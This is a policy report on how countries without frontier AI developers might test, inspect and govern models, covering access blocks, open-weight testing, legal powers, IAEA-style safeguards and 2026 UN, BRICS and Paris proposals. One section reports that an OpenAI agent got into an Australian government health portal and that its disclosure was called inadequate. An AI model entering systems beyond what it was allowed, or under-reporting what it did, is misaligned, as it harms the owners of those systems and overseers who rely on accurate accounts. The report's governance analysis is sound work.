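The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), with more than 100 million people, had no official access to any version of Claude until late September 2026. *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* (Mbaya, 2026) describes how people got around the block by using VPNs to hide their location and paying with cards issued abroad. By Mbaya's reading of Anthropic's terms, they were breaking the rules and could lose their accounts and whatever they had built. A company could not sign a contract for the service or promise its own clients that a product would still work the next month.

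A safety institute in Kinshasa would have had the same problem. It could not lawfully have run even the simplest test in the table, which involves putting questions in Lingala to the publicly available product.

The digital ministry credited its own outreach to Anthropic for the change. A Congolese organisation, CENSWEB, had also campaigned for it a few weeks earlier. Neither the ministry nor the company has explained the delay, and Mbaya refuses to guess. Sanctions, payment systems, tax and the company's own priorities are all possible reasons. The case shows that a government can be left with no rule to satisfy and no decision to appeal, because Anthropic publishes the list of supported countries but not its reasons for leaving one out. It does not show that there was hostility to the DRC or that campaigning works.

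### Testing open-weight models instead

Nobody could have switched off a downloaded model in June. Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, stayed available throughout, and an institute that had copied it could have carried on testing. Using only its own computers, such an institute can remove the model's safeguards, train the model further and repeat a test for years on exactly the same version.

The main drawback of testing only open-weight models is delay. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model gained a dangerous new cyber skill in January, an institute limited to open-weight models might first see it between May and August. The comparison covers only cyber ability, so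 the delay could be longer or shorter for biology or persuasion.

A four-month delay would be too long for a warning about a release, but studying the model would still be useful. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous skill, criminals can use it without a company watching their accounts. An institute that has studied the model can tell banks what to expect. For many countries, this may be more useful than a week of access to an unreleased American model.

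An institute can't use tests of an open-weight model to judge a particular closed product. Testing DeepSeek, for example, can't establish whether Claude will give safe medical advice in Amharic. An institute that relies on open weights also still depends on developers, since Chinese companies could stop publishing their best weights at any time.

### Borrowing another institute's access

The International Network's ten-language exercise used open-weight models, so no participant had to rely on someone else for access. A joint test of a closed model would need more care. Kenyan specialists could write prompts in Kiswahili and a marking guide. British staff could run the prompts on an unreleased model in their own secure rooms, and the Kenyans could mark the answers. The developer would get the findings before release without sending its model to another country.

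British ministers have shown some interest in sharing their institute's work. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from its work on Mythos Preview (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). That could mean joint tests of closed models or training courses. Joint tests would need the developers' consent, because their agreements are with Britain.

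An institute that borrows a partner's access also loses it when the partner does. In September, a Kenyan test of the newest American models arranged through Britain might have had to wait along with Britain's. A second partner such as Japan or Singapore would have done little to prevent this, since American officials wanted to review the models before the companies shared them with any international partner. Still, borrowing access is the cheapest way for a small institute to get evidence to a developer before a release. A written agreement could protect the Kenyan institute's contribution by guaranteeing that it sees all the answers to its own prompts and may publish a summary after the release.

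### Can the law compel access?

The European Union has gone furthest. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a company's documents leave doubts, or a model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its normal interface and, if necessary, to its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

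Those powers are only a few months old, and they apply to models that companies offer in the EU. A developer can avoid an inspection by keeping a model out of Europe, but it then loses European customers. The law therefore works best on products that companies badly want to sell, and less well on a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer shows to a few chosen partners.

Britain may also gain legal powers to test AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British protection, including the lack of statutory powers to access models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the government has proposed a clause for a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause is not yet law, and Smith considers the discretion it would give ministers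 very broad.

Brazil or Kenya could pass a similar law, but enforcing it would be harder. A country can collect a fine only if the company has an office, a bank account or customers within its reach. A company could also face conflicting orders, with one government requiring it to hand over a model and another forbidding it. In June Anthropic shut down its best product for every customer worldwide to obey the US government, because it has the most to lose in the United States. It would presumably also obey the US government if Brazil's government ordered the opposite.

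A more modest law can still require companies to give an institute access to whatever they sell in the country, for as long as they sell it there. That would cover most of the deployment risks that local testers are best placed to find. The law would also give the institute the right to run tests that might otherwise get its account closed.

### Bargaining power

Companies are more likely to comply with laws and requests when they would lose something by refusing. Brazil and Italy have both used this leverage, and neither needed AI testers to do so. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for defying its orders. Within six weeks X had complied, paid its fines and appointed a legal representative, and the court lifted the block. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks, until OpenAI had added privacy notices and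 an age check.

Companies sometimes withdraw a service rather than comply. In 2023 Meta stopped showing news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada because it did not want to pay publishers under a new law, even though Canada is one of the world's ten or so largest economies. A company could give up Barbados much more easily. The DRC could not have threatened to remove Claude in August because Claude was not available there.

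Public purchasing suits a small country better than a ban, because it offers the company money. A health ministry's contract could allow the national institute to test each major update in the ministry's own languages before doctors use it, and require the vendor to give notice before switching the service off. Several ministries buying together could ask for more. However, they would be buying a finished product and would be unlikely to also get a version without model safeguards.

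A government could also make test access a condition of a data-centre licence. This is only useful if the data centre runs the models the government wants to test, and the licence holder is often a cloud company that can't grant access on the developer's behalf. A government that asks for too much may lose the investment to a neighbour.

Minerals give a country even less direct leverage over model owners. The DRC mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, and the price rose sharply when it suspended exports in 2025. But most of that cobalt goes through Chinese refineries into batteries, so a shortage affects carmakers long before it affects Anthropic. Lithium has the same weakness. China's export controls on rare earths helped it win trade concessions from Washington in 2025, but China also refines around nine-tenths of the world supply. A country that only mines the ore can rarely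 win such concessions alone.

#### Can apparent bystanders matter?

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, make the broadest case that these countries have more influence than people assume. They are concerned with global catastrophe, in particular from AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes and carries out its own plans, and pursues aims that conflict with human values. They argue that researchers had looked almost entirely at the United States, China and Europe, and that India, Singapore, Brazil and others could affect whether such AI appears. Their argument has four parts:

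- Some of these countries could host the computers on which developers train highly capable AI.
- Developers rely on people there to rate models' answers, and use the ratings to train the models.
- Engineers there could retrain a powerful open-weight model into a more dangerous one.
- These countries have long shaped international rules, for example on climate change and on patents for medicines.

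The first three are conditional. If developers train models in India, for instance, then Indian law on training automatically matters to everyone.

The claim about training has held up only in part. The paper pointed out that India's fastest supercomputer ranked 75th in the world in 2023, and that a 10-megawatt data centre might be enough to train the most capable models. By 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI was already using a cluster in Memphis that needed about 150 megawatts. But the paper also cited plans by Amazon and Microsoft for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India, which would be ample. It also considered the United States unlikely to keep the best chips from countries like India. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped India's imports of these chips, though the Trump administration scrapped it before it took effect.

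Rating work gives a government less bargaining power than a data centre does, because a company can move the work to another country by hiring different people. The argument about open-weight models, however, has grown stronger, because retrained open-weight models become more dangerous as the gap to closed models narrows. The government of the country where somebody retrains such a model may be the only one able to intervene, and it needs no company's consent to do so.

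Abungu and colleagues are therefore right that these countries can matter, but mostly as places where something could go wrong. Being able to stop a dangerous project in Bengaluru doesn't give India a way to examine one in San Francisco. India would have to trade its cooperation for access, and the United States would have to want that cooperation enough to accept the trade.

### How Australia got answers

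Australia has no frontier developer either. In 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The prime minister's department led a rapid review across government agencies. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations, called the incident unacceptable and said the disclosure had been inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

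The same day, it announced a law for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's safety institute would supply the technical expertise. The government has not yet set a start date or said which models the law would cover.

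Australia could investigate because the agent had entered government systems. A government can examine its own server logs, question its own officials and ask the company for an explanation without testing the model. Such an inquiry can establish what an agent did on one website but not what the model might do next, so Australia now wants independent evaluations as well.

Other countries could copy the investigation more easily than the law. Australia is a rich American ally with a safety institute and a seat in the International Network, so a company has good reasons to answer its questions and stay in its market. Kenya has fewer of those advantages, but it also has authority over its own ministries and their records. It would need to keep those records long enough to be useful and have people who can read them. A government without an incident response team might never learn that an agent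 had been in its systems.

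## Is the International Atomic Energy Agency a good model?

Australia could investigate OpenAI's agent because the agent had entered Australian systems. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants routinely, without having to wait for an incident, and about 180 member states share the cost. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed an international AI institution in September 2026, he compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

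The comparison appeals to countries without frontier developers, because the agency gives such countries votes, training and technology. But it also inspects them much more closely than it inspects the United States or China.

### How the agency works

Governments approved the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Under the Statute, the agency's two jobs are to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help is not used for military purposes.

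All members meet once a year, but a 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. Under Article VI of the Statute, the outgoing Board picks the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials". It then adds the most advanced member from each world region not represented among the ten, which in practice brings the total to 13. The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, including at least five from Latin America and four from Africa. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto.

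The inspections and the accounting behind them go by the name of safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and plant operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors then check the records against what they can count, weigh and measure, and leave seals and cameras behind to show whether anyone moved material between visits. The basic sum is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

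Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 35 kg, and has 104 kg when inspectors measure its stock.

100 + 40 − 35 − 104 = 1 kg

The missing kilogram of plutonium may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off. The agency treats about 8 kg of plutonium as enough to make a bomb, so a 1 kg gap needs an explanation, but an 8 kg gap would be an emergency.

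This sum can't reveal a plant that the government never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared places at short notice.

The agency's inspection powers in a country depend on that country's status under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

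| States | What the agency may inspect |
|---|---|
| NPT members without nuclear weapons, such as Kenya, Brazil and Japan | All their nuclear material |
| The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Civilian sites that the government volunteers, from which the agency chooses a few |
| India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT | Particular plants and materials covered by separate agreements |

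If a state breaks its agreement, the Board can demand a remedy, cut off assistance and report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993. North Korea left the agency the next year and tested a bomb in 2006. The Council's five permanent members, who can each veto sanctions, are also the five nuclear-weapon states.

### What developing countries gained and what they did not

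At least 11 of the 35 governors on the Agency's Board come from Latin America and Africa, while the International Network has one African member and none from Latin America. A seat on the Board also has practical value. In February 2006 the governors voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. India voted in favour and South Africa abstained. The American ambassador in Delhi had warned publicly that Congress might kill a nuclear deal with India if it voted the other way. His warning suggests that India's vote mattered and that a powerful country could put pressure on India.

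India and South Africa got their seats because of the Statute's wording. The historian Gabrielle Hecht, in *Being Nuclear* (2012), connects South Africa's seat with the phrase about source materials, since in 1957 the country had plenty of uranium but no reactor. Minerals therefore once secured a place in oversight, but only for countries that controlled the mines. The original Statute also named Belgium as one of four uranium producers eligible for a seat, and its uranium came from the Congo, then a Belgian colony.

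India kept its seat through a much bigger crisis. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and it has never joined the NPT. But under Article VI its seat depended on how advanced its nuclear technology was, and India was still the most advanced country in its region.

South Africa lost its seat even though it met the same test. The Board gave the seat to Egypt in 1977, according to *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) by David Fischer, a former South African diplomat who became an agency official. Governors were objecting to apartheid, and nobody seriously thought that Egypt's technology was more advanced. Two years later, the General Conference rejected the South African delegation's credentials. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the NPT in 1991 and regained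 its seat after apartheid ended.

A future AI agency could adopt a similar rule and reserve a seat for the country with the most advanced AI testing in each region. A good safety institute could then win Kenya, Brazil or India a vote. South Africa's expulsion was justified, but it shows that a majority decides what "most advanced" means, so a country with a strong claim to a seat could still be denied one.

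Members also get practical help. The agency trains physicists and doctors from poorer countries and helps hospitals set up radiotherapy. In the 1990s, the agency and Tanzania released sterilised male tsetse flies over Zanzibar's main island until the species, which spreads a cattle disease, died out there. However, the agency pays for inspections mainly from compulsory dues and for much of this assistance from voluntary contributions, so donors can cut the part of its work that developing countries value most.

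The help these countries received did not make them equal to the nuclear-weapon states. The NPT promised them access to peaceful technology and committed those five states to negotiate on disarmament, yet all five still have nuclear weapons. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries also formed a group that restricts exports of the most sensitive equipment, even to countries whose plants the agency inspects. Jaswant Singh, soon to become India's foreign minister, expressed the usual Indian view of the treaty in the title of his 1998 article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

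### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The agency doesn't always work alone. In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. Both countries had secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material, and neither had joined the NPT.

Argentina and Brazil spent years building trust before the inspectors arrived. From 1987, their presidents visited each other's sensitive nuclear sites, so each country had seen some of what the other had been hiding. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) covers these visits and draws on interviews with former officials.

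ABACC's inspectors mostly work for national nuclear bodies and join missions when ABACC calls on them. Argentina's and Brazil's inspectors each check the other country's plants and report to a small secretariat, whose top post alternates between the two countries. The secretariat evaluates the findings, and a commission with two members from each government informs both governments of any irregularity. Neither government can therefore suppress a finding about its own plants, because the other has it too.

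In December 1991, Argentina, Brazil, their joint nuclear inspection agency (ABACC) and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all nuclear material in both countries under IAEA safeguards. It took effect in 1994. The two agencies inspect sites together and share equipment where they can, but the IAEA may take its own measurements, and each agency must reach its own conclusions.

That independence made the arrangement acceptable to the IAEA, which could use ABACC's work without having to trust it. The IAEA also gained access to every declared plant in two countries that had kept important facilities closed to its inspectors. It had a precedent in its similar 1973 agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community.

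Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission rather than for national governments. The Commission can penalise a plant operator that breaks the rules and, in serious cases, put the plant under outside administration. ABACC has no such power and relies on the governments of Argentina and Brazil to act against operators. A regional AI institute would probably start like ABACC, because few governments in Latin America or Africa would give a shared body the right to punish companies.

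ABACC has twice shown how a regional body can help its members. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, which it considered a commercial secret. After months of argument, Brazil and the agency agreed on a way to verify the uranium without a full view of the machines. In 2011 the supplier countries tightened their rules and made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology. Argentina and Brazil had not accepted the protocol, and the suppliers included an exception for states with a regional inspection system like theirs. That exception meets the measure of a real role used earlier, since other governments changed an international rule because of a regional institution.

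#### What a regional AI institute could copy

The staffing arrangement and the four-party agreement would both carry over well. Countries could keep their few testers in national jobs, call them up for joint projects and rotate the leadership. Under a similar agreement, an African institute and Britain's could run the same test together, share the answers and publish separate conclusions. If the conclusions differed, the developer would have to explain why.

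ABACC depends on a reciprocity that does not exist for frontier models. Argentina lets Brazilian inspectors into its nuclear facilities because Argentine inspectors may enter Brazil's. A Latin American institute would want to test models made by San Francisco companies, but it has no frontier laboratory to open in return. The companies have not agreed to any such exchange, and their access agreements are voluntary.

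Reciprocal inspection would work much better for the systems that governments use. If Argentine auditors examined a Brazilian welfare algorithm, Brazilian auditors examined an Argentine one, and both governments received both reports, it would be harder for a ministry to suppress a report like the child-welfare audit. The two governments could still agree to withhold the reports, so the agreement would need to set a date for publishing them. This version of ABACC would not need consent from anyone outside the region.

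### The proposals of 2026

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their call on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
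2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific capacity and "trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The second demand comes closest to the technical help that the IAEA provides. It could support regional institutes, though it comes with no money.

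Reports disagree about how many countries signed the call. At the launch, the signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) counts the 22 leaders as 22 countries. By 13 October, one commentator counted more than 30 countries, probably because the call stayed open to new signatures.

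Kenya and South Africa are the clearest Global South signatories on the original list. Singapore and Kazakhstan also signed, and some definitions of the Global South include them. No Latin American leader signed, and neither did India. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are on the list too, although The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country involved. Outlook India reports that India's foreign minister spoke the next day about keeping the Global South's concerns from being "deprioritised".

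The call is not binding. It creates no agency and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally like a UN body similar to the IAEA, but InfoCom reports that he left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN.

Others have proposed narrower bodies. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Such a body could be useful without inspecting anyone, provided companies had to report to it.

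The Paris Call of 9 November relies on the International Network instead of a new agency. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluation and a public store of non-sensitive test results, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The store would help a ministry in Lima or Accra that can't run its own tests. Arab48 (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, along with six states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Sierra Leone's leader took part in the meeting, but his country is not among the six.

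#### An agency that counts chips

The most detailed version of the nuclear comparison comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), in which Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes four institutions that would build on one another.

| Institution | What it would do |
|---|---|
| National regulation | Require companies to report very large training runs, assess their risks and, eventually, get approval to release the model |
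| International AI Agency | Spread research and benefits, set common rules and check that national regulators apply them |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips |
| Partnership led by the United States and its allies | Carry out frontier training in a joint public-private project |

The agency would grow out of the International Network, running evaluations at first and inspecting data centres later. Regulators could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to respond in time, it might be in use for a secret training run, but regulators would learn nothing else about what it was computing.

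Chips would play the role in this system that uranium plays in nuclear safeguards, and they are in some ways easier to control. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

For the Global South, the design would repeat the NPT's inequality. A country without certified regulation would lose access to advanced chips, while the United States and its allies would train the most capable models. Belfield also wants American companies to face audits and the agency to share benefits, but an import ban is less of a threat to the United States, whose firms design the chips, than to Kenya. Pakistan has warned that AI safety rules could become a form of gatekeeping.

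### Where the comparison breaks down

Safeguards accounting can detect when plutonium is removed from a plant because the removal reduces the plant's stock. If somebody steals a copy of an AI model, the developer still has the original, so an inspector comparing the opening and closing stock would find nothing missing.

Counting chips avoids this problem until the model is trained. Belfield cites 10²⁶ training calculations as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations and 30.8 million chip-hours, so a run at the threshold would need about 2.6 times as many chip-hours on the same chips.

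30.8 million × 2.63 ≈ 81 million chip-hours

That would take about 37,500 chips running for 90 days, and a company can't easily hide that many. But after training, a copy of a model like Llama can run on one server with eight chips. An agency could therefore help control who trains frontier models but would have little control over an open-weight model after release. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would be much less convincing if companies learned to train capable models with less computing power or across many sites.

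A chip count is also a poor measure of what a model can do. Capability tests are harder to reproduce than measurements of plutonium, which should give nearly the same weight in any two laboratories. Two evaluation teams may get different results from the same model because one found a better prompt. Governments would have to agree on a test, and on what to do when testers disagree, before an agency could "convene states" over a threshold, as the Finland–Norway call suggests.

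Private ownership of AI developers matters less than people often assume. Private companies also own nuclear plants in Japan, and IAEA inspectors can enter them because Japan's government has agreed to inspections and requires the owners to cooperate. An AI agency could work the same way if the developers' home governments wanted it to.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global AI regulator and urged governments to build their own expertise and share good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Donald Trump had told the UN a day earlier that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI (Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*). China's ambassador called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation,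 but that falls well short of accepting inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

Supporters of an agency can reply that the nuclear powers didn't agree at first either. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Chesterman argues that major institutions need a crisis, and traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even then, the agency took 12 years to open, and its first inspection agreement under the NPT, with Finland, took effect only in 1972. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, says he expects a treaty to take years. He would rather governments enforced existing European AI law and laws against hacking now.

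The terms the nuclear powers accepted should worry Global South governments more than the delay. The five accepted the NPT partly because it let them keep their weapons. If the United States and China accepted an AI agency on similar terms, its inspectors could count every chip in Nairobi but enter a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou only by invitation. Kenya might still want the training and the seat, but it would be joining a system that inspects AI importers and largely exempts the frontier developers, who create most of the model risk. Governments negotiating such an agency should insist that a developer's duty to accept inspection depend on how capable its models are, wherever it is based.

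### Komaitis's case for a network

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports most of the Finland–Norway call but doubts that it needs a central institution. He points out that nobody runs the internet as a whole. One organisation writes technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that computers use.

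His best example is computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted much of the early internet, and nobody coordinated the response. Governments, companies and universities then set up their own incident response teams, which put expertise close to the problems. In 1990 some of these teams founded a forum, FIRST, to exchange information.

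Komaitis wants the same for AI, with common standards that would let someone in London repeat a test designed in Nairobi. He doesn't think every country needs a frontier laboratory. The network he proposes would have shared methods, secure channels for sensitive findings, a way to accredit competent institutes, and "pathways to controlled model access".

Much of this could start without American consent, and Kratsios has asked for something similar. But Washington can accept the idea because it wouldn't be required to do anything. Internet companies follow common standards because a network that ignores them can't connect to the others. Response teams share warnings because a flaw in one network threatens the rest. But a developer that ignores an evaluator in Nairobi loses very little, and Komaitis's pathways to access don't change that unless somebody can require the developer to open them.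 Networks are good at spreading evidence, which may be enough for incident reports and language tests. But making a company hand over a model or delay a release would still take someone with legal power.

The internet was also under more central control than his account suggests. Until 2016, the American government had a contract with the body that coordinates domain names. Another weakness showed when Africa's regional registry, AFRINIC, tried to take back millions of addresses from the company Cloud Innovation. The company fought AFRINIC in the courts of Mauritius, where the registry is based, and at one point got the registry's bank accounts frozen. AFRINIC then went about three years without a working board, until an election in September 2025.

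An African AI institute could face the same tactics if it published a damaging report about a rich company's model. AFRINIC is a private company under Mauritian law, whereas ABACC was created by a treaty between two states. A regional institute would be safer with a treaty that protects its funds and published findings from lawsuits in the host country's courts.

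## Would the UN, BRICS or other forums give these countries more say?

A treaty for a regional institute would take years to negotiate, and an AI agency like the one for nuclear energy would probably take longer. But developing countries already have seats in other forums. They hold a majority in the UN General Assembly, and several of the largest belong to BRICS, an 11-member group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In July 2026 China founded an AI organisation with many developing countries as members. The United States and China have since agreed to hold talks that include no other country.

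### The UN's scientific panel

A UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report. It found that the Global South is especially vulnerable to AI misuse. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies and campaigners.

The UN secretary-general recommends the panel's 40 members, with at most two from any one country, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. In February 2026, 117 states voted for the proposed members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate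 and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States couldn't block the panel. But the panel runs no tests and can't make an American company show it a model. In *AI panel races against time*, António Guterres (2026) told the members that they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, so a South African professor on the panel doesn't give South Africa a vote. Every government gets a free review of the evidence, which is most useful to countries without scientists to compile one. This counts as being informed, the lowest of the four degrees of influence.

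### What the Geneva Dialogue recorded

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, which El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, so that developing countries could build and govern AI instead of only using it.

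Campaigners from the Global South wanted more. Before the meeting, two of their coalitions made five demands, which appear in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*:

- an end to "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour, minerals, water and energy from poorer countries without giving them power over AI
- common but differentiated responsibilities
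- accountability for companies
- fairer rules on data
- publicly owned computing power

The second demand comes from climate agreements, under which all countries must act, but those that did most to cause the problem and are most able to fix it must do more. For frontier AI, this would put the heaviest duties on the United States and China.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of "emerging convergence" identified in the co-chairs' summary. Participants broadly agreed that AI could help development if governments weigh its risks, that closing gaps in computing power and skills requires sustained investment, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. Only the campaigners' demand for computing power has a close match among these areas, and none of the four commits anyone to testing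 a model.

Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Finlay, the head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety. They have since argued, in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They also complain that scientists and diplomats work separately. They want a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before it meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and a trust fund to pay for participants from poorer countries. The channel would matter most to a new institute, because its published results could then reach negotiators.

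### The Bridgetown call

At the AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year. He wants it to bring together safety tests, standards and incident reporting. He also wants countries to be able to test AI in their own conditions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

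If governments write such a framework, developing countries could help set standards, the third degree of influence. The framework could, for example, require developers to publish safety results for each language they offer. Kenya or India could draft a much better rule if its own testers had already tried to produce such results.

Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the call contains no firm funding and that there is no evidence of support from Washington or Beijing. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI skills and infrastructure with about 3 billion dollars in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration names no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure the funding and the votes.

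McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN's approach deepens poorer countries' dependence on large technology companies, because spreading AI quickly relies on those companies' investment. This is a fair objection to a fund that buys cloud services from Microsoft or Google, but it applies much less to one that pays local testers' salaries.

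The summit's firmest proposals for conditions on AI relied on buyers' power rather than the UN. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, would have governments buy an AI system only if they have the right to cut it off. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making agreement to the principles of his Paris Call a condition of market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

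### South Africa's proposal to BRICS

In September 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, asked BRICS leaders in New Delhi to set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. iAfrica reports that he wanted four things to go with it:

1. principles to keep humans in control
2. mandatory reporting of serious incidents
3. stronger safeguards as models become more capable
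4. investment in developing countries' own AI capacity

He compared this with the oversight of aircraft, medicines, nuclear power and banks. The proposal would let developing countries supply evidence through a body they partly ran. Its fourth point addresses the complaint that safety rules only hold poorer countries back.

The bloc does not seem to have adopted the mechanism. On 12 September, its leaders approved a declaration calling for wider access to AI and cooperation on its safety, and promising to carry out an earlier joint statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access* (2026). Neither Mint nor The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* reports any agreement on an evaluation body. Diplomats usually settle such texts before leaders arrive, so Ramaphosa's proposal may have come too late.

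The declaration did welcome a BRICS channel for sharing information on cyber security in finance, along with yearly cyber exercises. Central banks could use these to warn one another about attacks involving AI agents. Ethiopia, a member with few specialists, would then get earlier warnings without needing a new institution.

A BRICS evaluation body would find it harder to get models to test. China is the only BRICS member whose companies build models close to the frontier. Anyone can already download many of these models, so the body would add most if Chinese developers let it test them before release. American companies would be very unlikely to send unreleased models to a group that includes China, Russia and Iran.

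South Africa has also yet to settle its own AI policy. On 26 April its government withdrew the draft national policy because the reference list contained academic sources that did not exist, a common fault in text written by chatbots. A panel under Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, is rewriting it. The new draft was due to reach the cabinet in November, with public consultation planned for January 2027.

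Ramaphosa's proposal may still be right, but other governments can reasonably ask what reporting South Africa requires from companies at home. The episode also shows why a country needs technical staff as well as good speeches. Officials published an AI policy without anyone checking whether its sources were real, and checking a developer's safety report is much harder.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

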